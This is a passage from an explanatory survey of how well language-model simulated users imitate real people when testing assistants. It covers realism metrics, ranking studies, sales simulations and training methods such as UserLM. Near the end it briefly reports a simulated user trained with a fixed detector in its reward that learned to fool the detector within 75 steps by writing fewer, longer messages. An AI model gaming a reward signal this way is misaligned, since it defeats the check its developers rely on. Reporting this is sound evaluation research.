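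When the same personas introduced themselves, the models mentioned gender in 89% of introductions and country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%. This may be realistic, since real people may not mention their class either, but the study had no human introductions for comparison. The questionnaire results are stronger evidence, although they come from a survey rather than a conversation. The study also didn't include the largest commercial models.

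### How users react to an unfamiliar assistant

Developers often use simulated users to test an assistant that no real person has used yet. A simulated user that perfectly imitates people's conversations with an older assistant may still react to the new one in ways real people wouldn't. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset designed at Google to test for this. It has 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes as if for themselves. About four fifths of the tasks went to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which had a worse search function, subtly misread requests and offered irrelevant trivia. Participants reported frustration more than twice as often with the bad assistant (0.16 against 0.06).

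The researchers built three simulated users with Gemini models. One had only a prompt, one also saw three similar real conversations before each message, and one had further training on the real conversations. They then applied three tests of realism.

The first test compares statistics such as the number of turns. These are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances from real users with the good assistant, along with the distances between two random groups of real conversations:

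| | Two groups of real conversations | Prompt only | Real examples | Trained on real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.033 | 0.791 | 0.343 | 0.622 |
| Words written by the user | 0.045 | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.230 |
| User turns with a question | 0.021 | 0.442 | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Accepted recommendations | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.197 | 0.183 |

Real data brought the simulated users closer to people, but none of them came as close as one group of people to another.

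For the second test, the researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a human had written the user's side. It gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 and classified about 99% of all conversations correctly. Even a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. Newer models are still easy to detect. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play a user, fooled at least one of three detectors in only 10.2% of conversations.

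People are less reliable than trained classifiers at detecting simulated users. *PersonaForge* reports a small blind study of 64 transcripts in which annotators correctly distinguished real users from simulated ones only 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 72% of the full system's transcripts to be human, against 75% of the real ones. This is a good result for the system, but a trained classifier might still find differences.

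When Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier only on conversations from the prompted user, it gave the simulated user trained on real conversations an average score of 0.963. A high score may therefore mean only that the classifier hasn't seen that kind of simulated user before. A low score may reflect a habit, such as perfect punctuation, that gives a simulated user away but has no effect on the assistant.

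The third test, counterfactual validation, measures how a simulated user reacts to an assistant unlike those in its data. The researchers gave two of the simulated users data from the good assistant only, then had them talk to the bad one. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The prompted user mostly failed to adapt. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a blog post about *ConvApparel*, describe it as "unnaturally polite and patient", although its prompt allowed it to leave if annoyed.

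With the bad assistant, the simulated users' distance from real users on accepted recommendations was 0.201 with the prompt only, 0.102 with real examples and 0.015 after training. According to the paper's text, the simulated user given real examples matched real users better on eight of 11 measures, but the paper's table shows that the trained user matched better. Meshi and colleagues tested only one kind of bad assistant, so the same simulated users might react less realistically to one that is repetitive or long-winded.

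The dataset also shows how hard it is to judge a user's feelings from a transcript. A judge model's satisfaction ratings correlated at only 0.165 with what participants reported. Human readers did no better, at 0.155, but their ratings correlated at 0.579 with the model's. A simulated user can therefore match the emotions that outsiders see in real conversations without matching what the users felt.

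### Following a persona and resembling a person

Persona adherence is how closely a simulated user follows its instructions, while fidelity is how closely simulated users resemble real people. A simulated user can improve on one and get worse on the other. For example, a model told to play a 42-year-old nurse who values honesty could mention her age, job and love of honesty in every message. Its adherence would be perfect but its fidelity would be low, because hardly any real nurses write to a chatbot like that.

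Kirk and colleagues measured how much simulated users repeat details from their profiles, on a scale from 1 to 10. Simulated users scored 3.62, compared with 1.36 for the people those profiles described. The simulated users' messages also scored lower for naturalness, at 2.27 against 7.28.

A more specific persona can make a simulated user less realistic. When Liu and colleagues replaced "a human user" with a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, GPT-5.2's conversations grew from 659 words to 2,102. The total variation distance between GPT-5.2 and real users in the personal facts they revealed rose from 58.0 to 91.5, and the distance also rose for the other two prompted models. This is likely because the persona gave the model more facts to mention, though the study didn't measure adherence to the persona. GPT-5.2's emotions became slightly more realistic.

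Xiao and colleagues found a similar problem with personality. They measured the gap between personas with high and low levels of a trait using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Personality differences between groups of people are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, and a value of 2 counts as huge. Every model that followed its assigned traits very closely had an average gap above 6, and one reached 13.7. Personas at opposite extremes should differ more than ordinary groups do, but a gap of 6 leaves almost no overlap, as if high and low levels of a trait were separate types of person.

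High quality scores don't show that simulated users behave like real ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge model gave simulated users an average of 0.851 and the reference conversations 0.772. Part of the gap arose because the rubric rewarded sustained follow-up and many of the reference conversations were short, so a rubric like this can give real people lower scores for being brief.

A developer can check adherence with only the persona and the transcript, even before an assistant has any users. Checking fidelity requires conversations with real people doing the same kind of task, preferably with a similar assistant, because people behave differently with different assistants.

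## Whether simulated tests reach the same verdict as tests with people

Simulated users can differ from real ones in all these ways and still lead a developer to the right conclusion. Whether they do depends on whether the developer wants to estimate an assistant's true success rate, pick the best of several assistants, or find the faults that real users will run into. A simulator can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another.

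Suppose real parents and two simulators test the same three dinner-planning assistants. The invented figures below are the percentages of conversations that end with a usable menu:

| | Real parents | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Assistant B | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| Assistant C | 45 | 60 | 60 |

Simulator 1 adds 15 points to every score. A developer who only wants the best assistant will still choose A, but one who promises customers an 85% success rate will disappoint them. Simulator 2 includes every allergy and time limit in its opening message. This raises B's score by 25 points and moves it into first place, because B never asks for these details. A's score barely changes, since A would have asked anyway.

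The scores don't show whether a simulator finds the faults that real users encounter. Suppose B fails 40 of 100 real parents, 30 of them because it never learned about an allergy. With Simulator 2 it fails 15, all because the recipes take too long. A developer who relies on the simulation will shorten the recipes and leave the allergy problem unfixed. Even if a simulator gave B the same score of 60 as real parents did, the failures could have different causes.

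### Success rates with 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* (March 2026), Zhou and colleagues had people take the simulated customer's place in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Three people attempted each task, for a total of 495 conversations with 451 participants. Each participant read the customer's instruction, played that customer in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

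The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. The sampling error on the human figure is only about 4 points either way, so the 14-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Simulated customers gave more details at once than people did and yielded more politely when something went wrong. In one airline conversation, the person rejected the agent's proposed changes and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the booking number and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. In another of the paper's examples, a person needed eight turns to return an air purifier and GPT-4o needed three. This example is less convincing because the person had run into an authentication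 error after giving the same name and postcode as GPT-4o.

The agent did worse than the human baseline with all four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues think these models were simply bad at following a complicated instruction, so the lower scores don't show that they were more realistic. UserLM, for example, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Earlier, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM, reported that GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user, and attributed the drop to more realistic users. Some of that drop could also have come from UserLM explaining the task badly.

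The 63.6% figure may also be the wrong one to aim for. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check of the final database, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement comes from requests that the shop's or airline's policy forbids. When the agent correctly refuses a refund, for example, it passes the check but the customer doesn't get what they asked for. Some of the tasks were also faulty. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which reuses the human conversations, kept only 483 of the 495 because the maintainers of τ²-bench had since removed several tasks.

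### Ratings that are too generous

Developers sometimes ask the simulated user how satisfied it was. To test such ratings, Zhou and colleagues gave models the same survey as the human participants, about the same conversations, and examined GPT-5.1's answers most closely. GPT-5.1 was on average 1.11 steps more positive than people about whether the agent felt human-like, which is 55% of the scale for a question with three possible answers. It was 0.83 steps more positive about using the agent again, on a five-step scale. Its overall score was higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

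GPT-5.1 gave more generous ratings than the human participants on some questions, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer therefore can't correct the model's ratings by subtracting the same amount from every answer.

### How the User-Sim Index works

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts concern the customer's behaviour: communication style, how the customer shares information, clarification, and reaction to errors. Each part averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the figure for people, the score for that count is

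$$\text{Dice} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

People wrote such short messages in 29.0% of their turns and GPT-4o did so in 1.0%, which gives a score of 6.7. People expressed uncertainty in 7.3% of turns and GPT-4o did so in 14.6%, which gives a score of 66.7.

The score depends only on the ratio between the two figures, so rare behaviour can affect it greatly. In a smaller comparison of 50 tasks, people asked clarifying questions in 0.8% of turns. A simulator that never asks one scores 0 on this measure, while one that asks in 1.0% of turns scores 89, although few readers would notice the difference between the two simulators.

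The fifth part concerns outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compare the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level. If level $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|p_b^{\text{sim}} - p_b^{\text{human}}\right|.$$

Sorting tasks by difficulty stops errors from cancelling out. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with the simulator, compared with 80% and 40% with people. Both overall rates are 60%, but the error is 0.10 because the rates differ by 10 percentage points in each group.

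The sixth part, $E$, is 100 minus the average gap between the model's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the scale. If $D_1$ to $D_4$ are the behaviour scores, the index is

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + E}{6}.$$

The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another:

| | People | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM |
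|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.081 | 0.140 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **60.3** | **62.0** |

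DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest, yet it reproduced people's success rates as closely as one group of people reproduced another's. GPT-5.1 had a high index, 73.5, but reproduced success rates less closely, with a calibration error of 0.172. The index could therefore mislead a developer who only needs an accurate success rate. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and advise reading its parts separately.

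Changing the prompt also showed that some parts can improve while others get worse. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to share information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its turns that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Among GPT models, a higher rating tended to go with a higher index, but in the other families the rating didn't reliably predict the index. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. These models are old now, but the result is a reason to test a new model as a simulated user before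 relying on it.

As a further check, the researchers replaced the GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking of five simulators on the index stayed nearly the same. But the study tested only one agent with real people, so it can't show whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly.

### Ranking nine assistants

SimulatorArena, from October 2025, can test whether simulated users rank assistants as people do, because it includes people's ratings of nine assistants. People held 909 conversations with the assistants, 450 about mathematics problems and 459 about writing a document. Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the user in a new conversation about the same task with the same assistant, and rate the assistant from 1 to 10, as the real user had.

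The plain simulated user knew the task and reasoned privately before each message. Other versions also had a profile, which a model extracted from the real user's conversation. A profile could cover what the user knew or wanted, how they wrote (such as their grammar mistakes) and how they interacted (such as how often they asked for clarification). A profile with only the interaction style worked best for tutoring, while the full profile worked best for documents.

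Most of the comparisons use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, profile | Documents, plain | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of writing style (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.73 | 2.94 |
| Similarity of interaction style (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 3.13 |
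| Judge's distance from chance when picking the real user (points) | 12.8 | 14.5 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
| Ratings of single conversations (correlation) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Ratings of 27 groups (correlation) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Ratings of nine assistants (correlation) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the results for the 27 groups, each of which combines one assistant with one difficulty level or type of document, and profiles helped a great deal here. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the judge, GPT-4o, because its ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at only 0.83 and 0.89.

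A developer choosing an assistant needs the last row, which shows no improvement for tutoring. A related measure in the paper implies that, of the 36 possible pairs of the nine assistants, the plain simulated student put two in the wrong order and the one with a profile put five. For documents, the number of wrong pairs fell from 15 to 13. With so few assistants, a change of two or three pairs is weak evidence of either improvement or decline.

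The simulated users ranked the assistants poorly for documents because people gave seven of the nine average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, which left hardly any order to reproduce. Only the two small Phi-3 models stood apart, and the simulated users clearly identified the weaker of them. Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93 across the nine assistants. Simulated users can be good at spotting a bad assistant and still be unable to choose between seven similar ones, which the people in this study couldn't do reliably either.

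The gains from profiles may also be smaller in practice. The researchers chose the best profile for each task using the same conversations on which they report its results, which tends to overstate its benefit. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulation was meant to reproduce. If a poor tutor left a student confused, the profile could describe a student who is often confused, making the simulated test more likely to reach the same verdict. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversations from which to build profiles.

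Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, showing it two conversations and asking which one involved the real user. The table shows how far the judge's accuracy was from the 50% expected by random guessing. The best tutoring profile improved agreement on ratings but made the simulated student slightly easier to identify. Another tutoring profile, with only writing style and a limit on message length, brought the judge within 5.1 points of chance, but its correlation over the 27 groups was 0.63. A developer therefore has to test separately whether a simulator passes as human and whether it gives the right ratings.

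### Scores and failures in tutoring

Dou and colleagues then used their best simulated users to test 18 assistants, some of which people had already rated. The simulated users may have reversed the ranking of two assistants. Real students reached the right answer 78% of the time with GPT-4o as tutor and 65% with GPT-4 Turbo. Simulated students did so 76% of the time with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4 Turbo. But each figure comes from about 50 conversations, and the real students chose their own problems. The simulated test also used a newer version of GPT-4o, so chance or the change of version could explain the difference.

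The tutoring data also allow a rough check on failures, because Dou and colleagues compared whether each real student and the matching simulated student solved the problem. Their figures imply that the two had different results in about 31% of cases with the best profile and 33% without one, compared with about 45% if the results had been unrelated. People differed from each other about as often, with different results in 35% of the 34 pairs who had the same problem and the same tutor.

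A simulated user is therefore unlikely to fail in exactly the same conversations as a particular person. To produce a useful list of faults, it only needs to lead to the same kinds of failure about as often. Neither SimulatorArena nor Zhou and colleagues' study measures whether it does. A wrong final answer alone doesn't identify the kind of failure, because the tutor may have made an error or may never have noticed that the student was lost.

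### Customers who decide not to buy

τ-bench's customers have another limitation, which comparisons with paid participants can't reveal. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that the prompt gives the customer a goal and tells the model to send the stop marker only when that goal is satisfied. A customer with the instruction to exchange a pet bed can't decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble. Willingness is an input to the test, so the agent's behaviour can't change it.

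That may be acceptable for returns, since most people who ask for one want it. But in sales, the agent is trying to influence whether the customer wants to go on. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also had assigned goals, so they couldn't lose interest as a real customer can.

Chen used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. The comparison works as follows:

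1. Take a real conversation and stop just before one of the parent's messages.
2. Give a language model the conversation so far and the parent's background, and have it write the next message.
3. Have another model place both the real and the simulated message on a scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
4. Subtract the real score from the simulated one.

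In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?", a difference of +3. Chen averaged these differences within each conversation and compared parents who eventually paid with those who didn't:

| Average difference | Did not pay | Paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| Prompt that allows the parent to lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

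With the ordinary prompt, the simulated non-buyers were too keen. They resisted in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers, and were considering a purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. Both groups were on the point of paying in 4.3% of messages. Chen says that the simulation reproduces buyers "almost exactly", but only their average matches. Simulated buyers were in the "considering" stage in 46.6% of messages, compared with 33.7% for real buyers.

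Allowing simulated users to lose interest made the non-buyers much more realistic but the buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that the model has learned to simulate a lack of interest but not which users should show it, and that a perfect simulator would have no gap.

That standard is too strict, because the simulator isn't told who will pay. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One then writes "Busy" and never pays, while the other asks "How much?" and later pays. The best possible simulator would produce each reply half the time. Its average score would be 1.5, which is 1.5 too high for the first parent and 1.5 too low for the second. The gap would be 3 even though the simulator produced the replies in the right proportions. Some gap is unavoidable because parents know more about their intentions than the conversation has revealed.

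A fairer requirement is that the errors average out over the real mix of customers. About 28% of the customers in Chen's data paid. Weighting the errors by that share gives an average difference of about +0.31 with the ordinary prompt and +0.02 with the revised one. So there is good evidence that an ordinary simulated customer is too interested, but only weak evidence that a prompt can't fix this. A developer could also supply the missing information by deciding in advance which simulated customers won't buy and telling them so privately.

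Simulated customers' excess interest can distort comparisons between agents because it depends on what the agent has just done. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents' messages were in the "considering" stage, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. An agent that keeps pitching would therefore gain more from simulated customers than one that asks questions, which could reverse their ranking. Chen didn't test two agents, so we don't know whether that would happen here.

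The study also compares only messages that a real parent wrote. A parent who stopped replying left no message to compare, so the data can't show how often simulated customers keep writing after a real one has stopped. Language models assigned all the stages, although a judge from a different model family found a similar gap.

### What a very high index score would mean

Newer user models are getting closer to people on the User-Sim Index. *OdysSim* (2026) presents a trained model that scores 93.2 on reaction to errors, compared with 93.5 for people. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) reports overall scores of 80.44 for the *OdysSim* model, 80.17 for its own model and 76.69 for GPT-5.5, compared with 91.75 for people. These totals leave out the survey answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' six-part scores.

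A user model could score 95, which is above the score for people, without being more human than they are. The human score measures how closely one group of about 150 participants matches another, and groups of that size differ partly by chance. A model tuned to the average of all three groups could match each group more closely than the groups match one another. If the developer had trained the model on those same conversations, its score would be weak evidence of how well it simulates other customers.

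The behaviour scores compare averages over many conversations, using word lists and text patterns, so a score of 95 would not mean that the model behaves like a person 95% of the time. The score for reaction to errors uses only three counts: emotional words, accusations and changes of approach. Zhou and colleagues count these in all of the customer's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A simulated customer could therefore match people on accusations by writing "this is unacceptable" at random, whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

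Giving every simulated customer the same habit can also raise the score. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tested simulated customers who all followed a single behaviour called "Fragment". They scored 72.0 on airline tasks and 79.6 on retail tasks, compared with 67.5 and 72.0 for the benchmark's default customer. An index built on averages can't penalise this uniformity, even though real customers don't all behave the same way. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports feedback, meaning and interaction style separately rather than as a single total, because simulated users may write like real users without behaving like them.

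These counts are still useful for finding obvious problems. If a simulated customer is polite in half its messages and people are polite in 15%, the developer knows what to look at, and the check is easy to repeat after each change to the prompt. A high score shows that such differences are small for the kind of customer in the study, mostly English-speaking Americans playing the role of customers. To show that the simulation can also be used to choose between agents, the developer would have to test at least two agents with both real and simulated customers and check that the same agent does better with both.

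## Making simulated users more realistic

Companies train language models to give thorough, clear and helpful answers, but developers ask the same models to play people who are brief, vague and impatient. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Tarek Naous and colleagues blame this mismatch for much of the unrealistic behaviour of simulated users. A real parent writes "week of dinners, 2 kids, nothing weird" because typing takes effort and the details can wait. A prompt that asks an assistant model to play this parent has to work against the model's training to be thorough and clear.

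### Why assistants make poor users

Naous and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two small Llama models to play users. The prompt explained that users make typos, avoid typing and reveal information gradually. The table compares the two GPT models with UserLM, which the researchers had trained on real users' messages. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM | Real users |
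|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the instructions (lower is better) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Looks human to a detector of AI text | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Remains the user when the assistant asks for help | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
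| Keeps to its request when the assistant suggests something else | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

In the test for the fifth row, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, simulating the user, supplied an answer about 61% of the time, reverting to the assistant's role.

The paper's results only partly support the stronger claim in its abstract, that better assistants make worse simulated users. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on three of the six measures and lost on the other three, although the paper's text reports only two wins. The weaker claim in the discussion section, that a stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better user, fits the later evidence. Of the six prompted models that Gul and colleagues tested in October 2026, the powerful GPT-5.6 Sol produced usable conversations most often, but only 6.7%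 of the time.

Naous and colleagues provide better evidence for the proposed cause. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same user messages, changing only the starting point. The first copy started as a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to be an assistant, and the second as a finished assistant. The detector gave the first copy 80.2 for looking human and the second 56.5, so about a million training examples hadn't fully removed the second copy's assistant habits. Those habits have some use, though, since the second copy kept to its request slightly more often.

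### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to instruct the simulated user to behave realistically. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tells its simulated user, Claude Sonnet 5, to write briefly, disclose information gradually and vary its effort, then edits the typing to make the messages less tidy. A developer can add all this in an afternoon, and gradual disclosure in particular changes what the assistant has to do. But GPT-4o had similar instructions in the test above, and the detector still recognised its messages almost every time.

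Instructions about style can also make a model follow its persona less closely. *CustomerSim* (2026) tests models that play shoppers and finds that they often accept products their personas should reject. Of the changes the researchers tried, only style instructions made the shoppers sound noticeably more human, but they also severely reduced persona adherence. In the dinner example, a simulated parent might write convincingly careless messages and then accept the peanut noodles. Detailed profiles drawn from real conversations, like those of Dou and colleagues, can bring simulated ratings closer to people's, but the developer must first have those conversations.

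### Evolving a persona generator

A developer with some real conversations can use them to improve the program that writes the personas. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, did this for customer service, coding and general chat. Their personas are extra instructions that should change how the simulated user communicates but not what the user wants.

They began with four behavioural axes, each of which a persona can switch on or off: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. The search could rewrite the axes too, and one of the resulting programs had five quite different ones:

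- **Bursty:** the user splits a thought across several short messages.
- **Information gating:** the user gives at most one piece of information per message.
- **Digital dialect:** the user types in lower case, with typos and shorthand.
- **Selective attention:** the user answers only the last thing the agent mentioned.
- **Emotional leakage:** stress shows through, for example in repeated question marks.

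The new axes describe things a user does, which a model can follow more easily than a label like "ambiguous". To find them, the researchers repeated these steps up to 70 times:

1. The current program writes 5, 8 or 10 personas for each of five tasks, with the number rising as the search goes on.
2. A language model plays each persona in a full conversation with an agent.
3. Software reduces the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message, the share of very short messages and how often the user pushes back.
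4. A scoring formula compares these numbers with those of real users.
5. A language model reads some of the best and worst conversations and writes a critique, and another model uses it to rewrite the program.

An archive keeps the best program of each kind, so that the search doesn't settle on a single style too early. The score is a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage. Human-likeness is the average probability, according to a trained classifier, that a person produced the 19 numbers. Coverage checks that the personas spread out as real people do. Let $e_1$ be the average distance from each real user to the nearest simulated one, $e_2$ the average distance from each simulated user to the nearest real one, and $d$ the average distance between two real users. Then

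$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2d}\right).$$

Suppose message length is the only feature, and three real users average 2, 10 and 30 words per message. If three simulated users all average 10 words, then $e_1 = 9.3$, $e_2 = 0$ and $d = 18.7$, so coverage is 0.75. If the simulated users instead average 2, 10 and 25 words, coverage rises to 0.91.

On retail tasks from τ²-bench, with a Qwen model as the user, the search made a large difference:

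| | Default user | Personas from a single prompt | Evolved personas | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.107 | 0.291 | 0.784 | 0.953 |
| Coverage | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.602 | 0.614 |

Sixteen people also read 87 retail conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They chose "human" for 80.4% of the evolved users, 80.0% of the real ones and 46.5% of the default ones.

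A program that optimises 19 numbers may improve only those numbers. To check, Chopra and colleagues repeated the search with a general-purpose measure of meaning in place of the 19 features, and human-likeness still reached 0.70. However, every simulated user was so far from the real ones on this measure that half of the coverage formula no longer distinguished good programs from bad, and they had to drop it. The evolved users type like people, but the content of their messages is still easy to distinguish from that of real users.

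A simulated user can also seem human but fail to convey the task. In one published example, a customer wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip. The instructions for one persona, an annoyed retired teacher, tell the model to "forget" the half zip and misspell the customer's email address. If the agent then sends the wrong jacket, the simulated user caused the failure. The classifier gave this persona 0.975 for human-likeness. The score has no term for whether the user still conveyed the task, and developers who use this method should add one.

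### Training on the user's messages

UserLM takes more work but doesn't rely on an assistant pretending to be a user. In ordinary training on conversations, a model learns to predict the assistant's reply $a_t$ from the history $h_{t-1}$ and the user's message $u_t$. Naous and colleagues reversed the roles, so their model learns to predict the user's message from the history and a short summary of the user's goal, $g$:

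$$\text{assistant: } \max \log P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad \text{UserLM: } \max \log P(u_t \mid g, h_{t-1}).$$

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The researchers first removed near-duplicates; one prompt template alone appeared in 81,196 conversations. GPT-4o then summarised each user's goal without the details. For a user who wrote "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria", the summarised goal was only to get recommendations of places to see there. A conversation with three user messages provides four training examples, one for each message and one for the marker that ends the conversation.

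The summary is deliberately vague so that it gives the model enough of a goal for a developer to direct it to a task, but not a complete goal that the model would repeat.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. When both models were given the same summary of the user's goal, UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4 on real users' messages from a different collection, while an assistant version of Llama of the same size had a perplexity of 36.3.

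UserLM's weakness is that it leaves things out. This may explain much of the drop in the assistant's success rate when UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the user, as the breakdown by task suggests:

| | Mathematics, GPT-4o as user | Mathematics, UserLM | Coding, GPT-4o as user | Coding, UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Assistant's success rate | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |

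In coding, the two simulated users revealed about the same amount of information, and the assistant's success rate fell by 7 points. In mathematics, UserLM revealed much less, and the rate fell by 39 points. Every piece of information in a math problem is necessary, so no assistant can solve one if the user leaves out a number. UserLM's messages were short partly because the researchers rejected any longer than 25 words, to stop it from revealing the whole problem at once.

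### Sounding natural and staying on task

Prompted models usually convey the task but don't sound like users, while trained models sound like users but often don't convey the task. Gul and colleagues, who include two of UserLM's creators, built UserLM-2.0 to do both. They count a simulated conversation as valid if it meets four conditions:

- The user doesn't copy its instructions, repeat an earlier message word for word or turn into the assistant.
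- The user conveys at least 80% of the details of the task.
- The user ends the conversation.
- At least one of three detectors considers the user more likely real than simulated.

The first three conditions measure task fidelity, and the last measures naturalness. One detector specialises in the simulator under test, another covers all the simulators in the study, and the third is Pangram, a commercial detector.

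| | Details conveyed | Ends the conversation | Sounds natural | Valid | Cost of 100 valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 45.5% | 4.9% | 3.4% | $20.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 49.8% | 10.2% | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| UserLM | 64.2% | 37.5% | 50.2% | 13.0% | $0.16 |
| UserLM-2.0, first stage only | 76.0% | 62.5% | 68.2% | 27.8% | $0.19 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 46.2% | $0.11 |
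| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.2% | – |

The first stage of training is the same as UserLM's, with newer data. In the second, the model practises whole conversations and receives a reward for each:

$$r = q\,(c + n + e).$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the conversation meets the first condition and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the share of details the user conveys, and $n$ is 1 if the user fools a detector and 0 if not. The term $e$ is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying every detail, −0.2 if the user ends it too early, and 0 if the user doesn't end it. A user who fools the detector but conveys only four of five details before ending the conversation scores $0.8 + 1 - 0.2 = 1.6$. One who conveys every detail and then ends the conversation, but doesn't fool the detector, scores $1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2$.

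The detector also has to keep learning. When Gul and colleagues left it unchanged, the simulated user learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages, so they retrained it every 25 steps. With no reward for naturalness, 42.0% of conversations sounded natural, but only 14.0% did when a language model rated naturalness and 11.3% when the detector was left unchanged.

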